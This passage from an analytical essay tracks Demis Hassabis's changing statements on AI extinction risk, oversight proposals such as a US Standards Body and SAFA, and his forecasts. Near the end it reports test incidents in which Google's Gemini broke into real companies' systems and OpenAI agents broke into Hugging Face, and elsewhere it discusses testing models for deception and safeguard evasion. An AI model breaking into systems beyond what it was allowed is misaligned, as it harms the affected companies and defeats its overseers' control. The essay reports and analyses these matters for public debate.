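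The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, didn't sign either, because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted governments to ban frontier development outright. Not signing therefore doesn't show that someone thought the danger was small.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

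The Center for AI Safety explained on the page for its *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. It wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took these risks seriously. It kept the statement to one short sentence so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The list began with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, followed by Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. All three of DeepMind's founders signed, although Suleyman had left by then to run Inflection AI. Bill Gates, whom Hassabis had rebuked in 2017, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023)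 noted that Meta's leaders had not.

Musk isn't among the signatories named on the Center's page, though two co-founders of his AI company, xAI, are. Musk backed the pause letter and Hassabis the extinction statement, so they were on opposite sides again. They disagreed about whether to stop building AI for six months, which the later statement didn't mention, but probably not much about whether AI could be catastrophic. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that many leading figures who hadn't signed the pause letter signed the extinction statement.

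Signing the statement committed Hassabis only to the view that AI might cause human extinction and that reducing the chance deserved about as much effort as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no date, probability or policy, so a signatory could expect AGI in five years or fifty, put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent or 90 per cent, and support or oppose any particular law.

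The extinction statement is therefore logically compatible with what Hassabis said in 2015, when he paired his long forecasts with calls to start the debate. But its tone is hard to reconcile with his and his co-founders' claim that year that the reality was "not so extreme" as the media's doomsday pictures. "Global priority" is also much stronger than "start the conversation".

### Why he signed it

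Hassabis explained himself six weeks later to Nilay Patel (2023), in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, an interview released on 10 July. He said of the risk of extinction, "I don't think it's likely, I don't know on the timescales." He added that AI was "nowhere near that now", and that the next few years' technology wouldn't pose the danger either. But he didn't want people to wait until just before it happened to start thinking about it. He said they should use the next five or ten years for research, above all on better tests of what the most advanced systems can do.

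This is very close to the argument he had made to the BBC in 2015, but he had shortened his forecast from decades to perhaps five or ten years.

Hassabis gave Mallaby a longer account, which williamkiely also quotes. He had "thought long and hard" about signing, and would have liked another sentence acknowledging the benefits of AI. He signed because he thought people the public trusted should speak up against the view that AI carried "no risk at all". He had in mind Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who was sure there was a safe way to build AI and that developers would therefore use it. Hassabis objected that nobody yet knew the safe way, and that even if LeCun found it, half the world might still build AI the wrong way. He said nobody knew the chance of catastrophe, "but it's nonzero". He suspected the risk was significant, and thought things would go OK if there was time to do the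 work properly.

Plenty of things with a nonzero chance of killing everyone aren't global priorities, so his other word, "significant", fits the statement he signed better than "nonzero" does. The account does help explain why he sounded so different in 2015. He was then correcting Musk and Hawking, who he thought were frightening the public, while in 2023 he was correcting LeCun, who he thought was reassuring it too much. Someone whose view stayed somewhere in the middle would have sounded calm in 2015 and alarmed in 2023.

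### Marketing or distraction

Critics attacked the statement on the day it came out. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that "AI bros" were screaming "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Goudarzi asked why people with such grave fears kept building AI when, unlike a tsunami, it was something they could slow or stop. An essay in Undark predicted that the call to prevent extinction would lead to vague white papers and workshops, far less than was needed to undo the harm AI was already causing to jobs, equality and the environment. It also called doomsaying "great marketing" and suggested that AI scientists had an interest in making their work sound powerful.

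The marketing charge doesn't fit Hassabis well. In January 2016, when he had no chatbot to promote, he privately warned Musk that OpenAI's openness might increase the risk to the world. The charge fits many of the other signatories even less, since they included professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons and had nothing to sell. It came back in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) answered that influential people had been saying much the same for years, including Musk, Amodei and Hinton, who has estimated 10 to 20 per cent. Musk and Amodei run AI companies, so their warnings are poor evidence against the marketing charge, but Hinton's are good evidence. If the warnings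 were meant to win the public over, they also worked badly. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes company founders who seem baffled that people took them at their word.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, responded to the complaint about distraction in the press release, saying that the industry and governments should confront the risk to human existence while also grappling with immediate problems such as misinformation and malicious use. That's reasonable, because people can care about more than one danger, but politicians have limited time, and Hendrycks didn't say how they should divide it.

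Goudarzi's question is harder for Hassabis to answer. When Patel asked how he balanced the warning with his need to win, he called it "a creative tension" and offered the slogan that Google wanted to be "bold and responsible". Mallaby gave Goldsmith a better defence. He said people could call it hypocrisy, but that if Hassabis left to become a professor, the race would carry on without him and the world would be no safer. But every leading laboratory can say the same about itself, and if they all act on it, none of them will slow down.

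A six-month pause starting in March 2023 would probably have delayed Gemini, the next generation of large models that the merged Google DeepMind was working on by July. The extinction statement didn't require Hassabis to delay anything.

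## Calls for international oversight, June 2023 to December 2026

Hassabis first set out a policy of his own in October 2023, five months after signing the extinction statement and a week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He said the world had taken too long to coordinate on climate change and couldn't risk the same delay with AI, as Milmo reported in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (2023).

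Hassabis wanted to start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reports to governments on climate science. He then hoped for "a Cern for AI safety", an international research centre modelled on the European particle physics laboratory. There might one day also be an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN agency that inspects nuclear facilities, to audit AI systems. He told The Guardian that he could imagine a model having to pass 1,000 or even 10,000 tests to earn a safety Kitemark, the British symbol for products that meet a standard.

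Only the inspectors, and perhaps the tests, could have restrained a company, and Hassabis was vaguest about those. The IPCC is also an odd model for someone worried about delay, because the slow response to climate change that he criticized happened while governments were reading the reports it has published since 1990.

The interview is a poor guide to his timeline. The Guardian paraphrased him as saying that AGI was a long time away, but Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023) quoted a version in which "god-like" AI was a long time away. The second version fits better with his remark in May that AGI could be just a few years off.

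### Doubts about cooperation

In February 2025 Hassabis still wanted international rules but had no plan for getting them. At that month's AI summit in Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign a communiqué on AI safety that contained no enforceable commitments. He said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* that rules had "to be international" because otherwise nations would compete. He brought up climate change again, this time as evidence that countries were cooperating less.

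Two months later, Perrigo asked Hassabis what kept him up at night, and he named international standards and cooperation (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, 2025). He wanted standards for how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them and how people use them, since a system built anywhere can affect people everywhere. In June he called such cooperation "difficult" in "today's geopolitical context" (The Star, *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'*, 2025).

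International oversight became harder to achieve in February 2026, when the Trump administration said at the Delhi summit that it totally rejected global governance of AI. An interviewer there asked Hassabis whether he could slow the technology down to give experts more time. He answered that his firm was "only one player in the ecosystem", MyJoyOnline reported.

He explained this more fully at Stanford that spring, describing the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a laboratory that takes longer to make its product safe loses ground to one that doesn't. He told his audience that, with a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, even if that took ten years longer, and released specialised tools such as AlphaFold along the way. In 2023 he had wanted a CERN only to study safety. The Stanford proposal was much closer to his old idea of a singleton, though he now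 spoke of it as a missed chance. He thought governments urgently had to get involved, but also that any rule written two years earlier would already be "ancient history". According to McDowell, he promised to present some ideas later in the year.

### His forecasts and his view of the risk

In April 2025 Hassabis told Perrigo that AGI was maybe five to ten years away. He gave the same range that December in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*, and guessed AGI would take one or two more breakthroughs as big as AlphaGo. At Stanford he seems to have said 2030, plus or minus a year, though the automatic transcript garbles the number. In July 2026 he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said much the same in September at a summit King Charles hosted in Scotland.

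Hassabis's timeline shortened less than the change in his wording suggests. The early end of his 2025 range was five years away, in 2030, and in 2026 he was still saying about 2030. He had stopped mentioning the later half of the range, so he was more confident.

He also has a demanding test for AGI, which is whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew in the 1900s. Sam Altman expected AGI during Trump's presidency and Dario Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026, but Hassabis told Perrigo that people had watered down the definition, sometimes to raise money. So part of his disagreement with Altman and Amodei is about what AGI means.

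Hassabis was less definite about how severe the risk was. When Perrigo asked whether AI systems would deceive people and escape their control by default, or whether this was only a remote possibility, he said the right answer was "somewhere in the middle". He took the disagreement among very smart people as a sign that nobody knew enough to quantify the risk. He said keeping control might turn out to be easier than people had expected, but he thought there was "still significant risk".

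Disagreement among experts is a good reason to be uncertain, but "in the middle" sounds too reassuring. If half the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the other half at 50 per cent, someone who trusts both camps equally should put it at about 25 per cent, which few people would call a moderate risk.

He was more definite about misuse. In December 2025 he named cyberattacks on energy and water systems as a possible catastrophe and said this was "probably almost already happening now".

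### The Standards Body

Hassabis published his plan in July 2026 in a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He predicted that AGI might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He asked the United States to create a Standards Body to test frontier models, the most capable models at any given time.

Hassabis had been briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials for months, but the timing also helped. In June the administration had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He wanted the new body to be running before the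 end of the year.

He modelled the Standards Body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would likewise provide most of the Standards Body's funding, which would have to cover first-rate researchers and computing power. He told Axios that independent experts should hold most of its board seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

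The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them as AI improved. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". This would apply to models from any country, whether or not they were released openly. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, protect their systems from intruders and spend enough on safety research.

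At first these laboratories would share their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". His wording makes 30 days a maximum, so a company could arguably comply by sharing its model the day before release. The testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get round its safeguards. They would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security. The companies would help design the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

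Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", the government could require frontier models to pass them before deployment in the American market. Hassabis thought this could happen quickly, but he gave no date and didn't say who would judge whether the tests were good enough.

He was even briefer about slowing down, writing that the scheme "could be ratcheted up if the seriousness of the situation demands", including by coordinating a slowdown among the Frontier Labs. He didn't explain what would trigger a slowdown, who would order it, how long it would last or how anyone would catch a company that cheated. His objections to the pause letter, about China and monitoring, also apply to a slowdown. The Standards Body would make monitoring easier, because it would know which companies had frontier models and would employ people able to test them. But a Chinese company that ignored the body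 would lose only its American customers.

### From a world body to an American one

In Paris, Hassabis had said that rules must be international because otherwise nations would compete. Seventeen months later he proposed that the United States go first, though he still hoped the American scheme would lead to shared international standards.

There was a good practical case for a testing body designed and overseen by Washington. Washington had rejected global governance, and most of the leading laboratories are American. Foreign companies that wanted to sell in the United States would also have a reason to take the tests. But ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* noted that China had just called for a global AI organisation open to every country rather than one led by the United States. Beijing could easily see a body run by Washington as part of the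 AI race.

The plan is weakest on one of the dangers that made Hassabis impatient. He told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber abilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. A rule about deployment in the American market wouldn't stop a developer abroad from publishing such a model for anyone to download.

### What the essay left out

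In the essay, Hassabis mentioned cybersecurity, possible nuclear and biological risks, and the need to "maintain control" of systems that improve themselves. Readers who know the field will recognise the last of these as the usual worry about superintelligence, but newcomers may not. He didn't use the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophe", or mention that he had signed a statement about human extinction.

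This may well have been tactical, since he was trying to persuade an administration that had until recently preferred to leave AI alone. It irritated Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Soares complained that Hassabis, by writing that "even the experts disagree", glossed over what they disagree about, which is whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5 per cent or at least 50 per cent.

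Soares also thought the remedy far too weak. He said Hassabis wanted a body to find out whether models were dangerous, but had no plan for what to do if they were. That's slightly unfair, because compulsory tests would keep a dangerous model off the American market. But a company could still use the model internally to build a more powerful one. Eli Tyre asked whether a model that a company never released would escape the scheme entirely, and Aaron Scher argued that much of the risk comes from such internal use. Scher also doubted that the body could verify or enforce a slowdown, and wanted a long-term international treaty instead. Connor Leahy objected to giving the industry any regulatory power, and wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence.

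Supporters saw the plan as a useful first step. Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed it, saying that everyone at the frontier now agreed that outsiders should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards. Peter Wildeford thought the body would be better than nothing, but that the industry might capture it. He also thought FINRA was a poor model without an equivalent of the SEC above it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that design choices would decide whether such a regulator worked.

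The supporters are right that any slowdown would need a body like this, because somebody has to determine which models are dangerous before governments can agree to stop building them. But this first step helps only if there is time for the later ones, and Hassabis's own forecast left three or four years for voluntary tests, compulsory tests, an international agreement and perhaps a slowdown.

### What became of the plan

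On 15 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal.

By then the government's part in it was in trouble. Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. Officials then told the three companies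 to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

The companies therefore planned a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they hoped to launch by early 2027 "without government oversight", according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners hadn't decided whether it should run tests itself, and they didn't expect Meta or many open-source developers to join in the first round. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, pointed out that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. Without it, SAFA has no obvious way to keep a model that fails testing off the market. Wildeford had thought even the original plan too dependent on the industry.

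On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree urgently that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Hassabis reposted the statement within hours. He wrote that human oversight and adaptable safety standards were essential, and that he looked forward to working with governments, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026). In the words reported, he endorsed the principle but didn't mention a global agreement, although headlines presented this as backing for global oversight. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warned that Burnham would need the support of the United States and China, a problem Hassabis had already run into in Paris.

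### The weapons promise

Critics also say that Hassabis has not kept to the safeguards he already had. He won a ban on military use from Google in 2014, and in 2018 he signed a pledge not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. In 2025 he co-wrote the post in which Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance. In 2026 the company signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose.

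Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over the contract, had organised a petition against it that more than 250 employees signed. He also messaged Hassabis to propose a review body. By Turner's account, Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who let the proposal stall until Google signed.

Hassabis had given Perrigo his defence in April 2025, before the contract. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said. He said the fundamental principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that companies needed to work with democratic governments because the world had become more dangerous. He added that openly available models had given everyone access to much of the technology anyway.

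Those are serious reasons for changing a policy, but they don't show that the policy stayed the same. A ban on weapons work is different from a promise to weigh benefits against harms, because the ban holds even when someone thinks the benefits are larger. Google may have overruled him. If so, his plan to rely on trust inside the company, after he failed to win legal independence, didn't protect the condition he had most clearly cared about in 2014. Either way, the change is a reason to be wary of the voluntary stage of his Standards Body.

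### Scoring the old forecasts

Musk's ten-year limit for "something seriously dangerous happening" ran out in November 2024. A fair test is whether, by then, an AI system had caused deaths or major damage by its own actions, or had escaped its developers' control. None had, so his prediction was wrong. His defenders could count AI-assisted fraud or propaganda only by making the forecast so mild that hardly anyone in 2014 would have disputed it. If they argued instead that he predicted only a risk, no outcome could have proved him wrong, because a risk can be real even if nothing goes wrong.

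One of Hassabis's two forecasts in 2015 was that any technology people needed to worry about was many, many decades away. For that to be right, nothing worrying could appear before about 2045. In September 2026 The Indian Express reported, in "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI", that Google's model had entered real companies' systems during tests, which Google confirmed. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety test. These incidents came about eleven years after his forecast. He might reply that he had been thinking of machines taking over. But by July 2026 he was calling AI's cyber risks "warning shots" and asking for urgent action, so by his own later account he was wrong by decades.

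His other forecast, that AGI was many decades away, is still unresolved. If it proves right, his current forecast of around 2030 will be badly wrong.

If breaking into a real company's systems counts as "seriously dangerous", Musk's deadline was less than two years too early, and he came much closer than Hassabis did.
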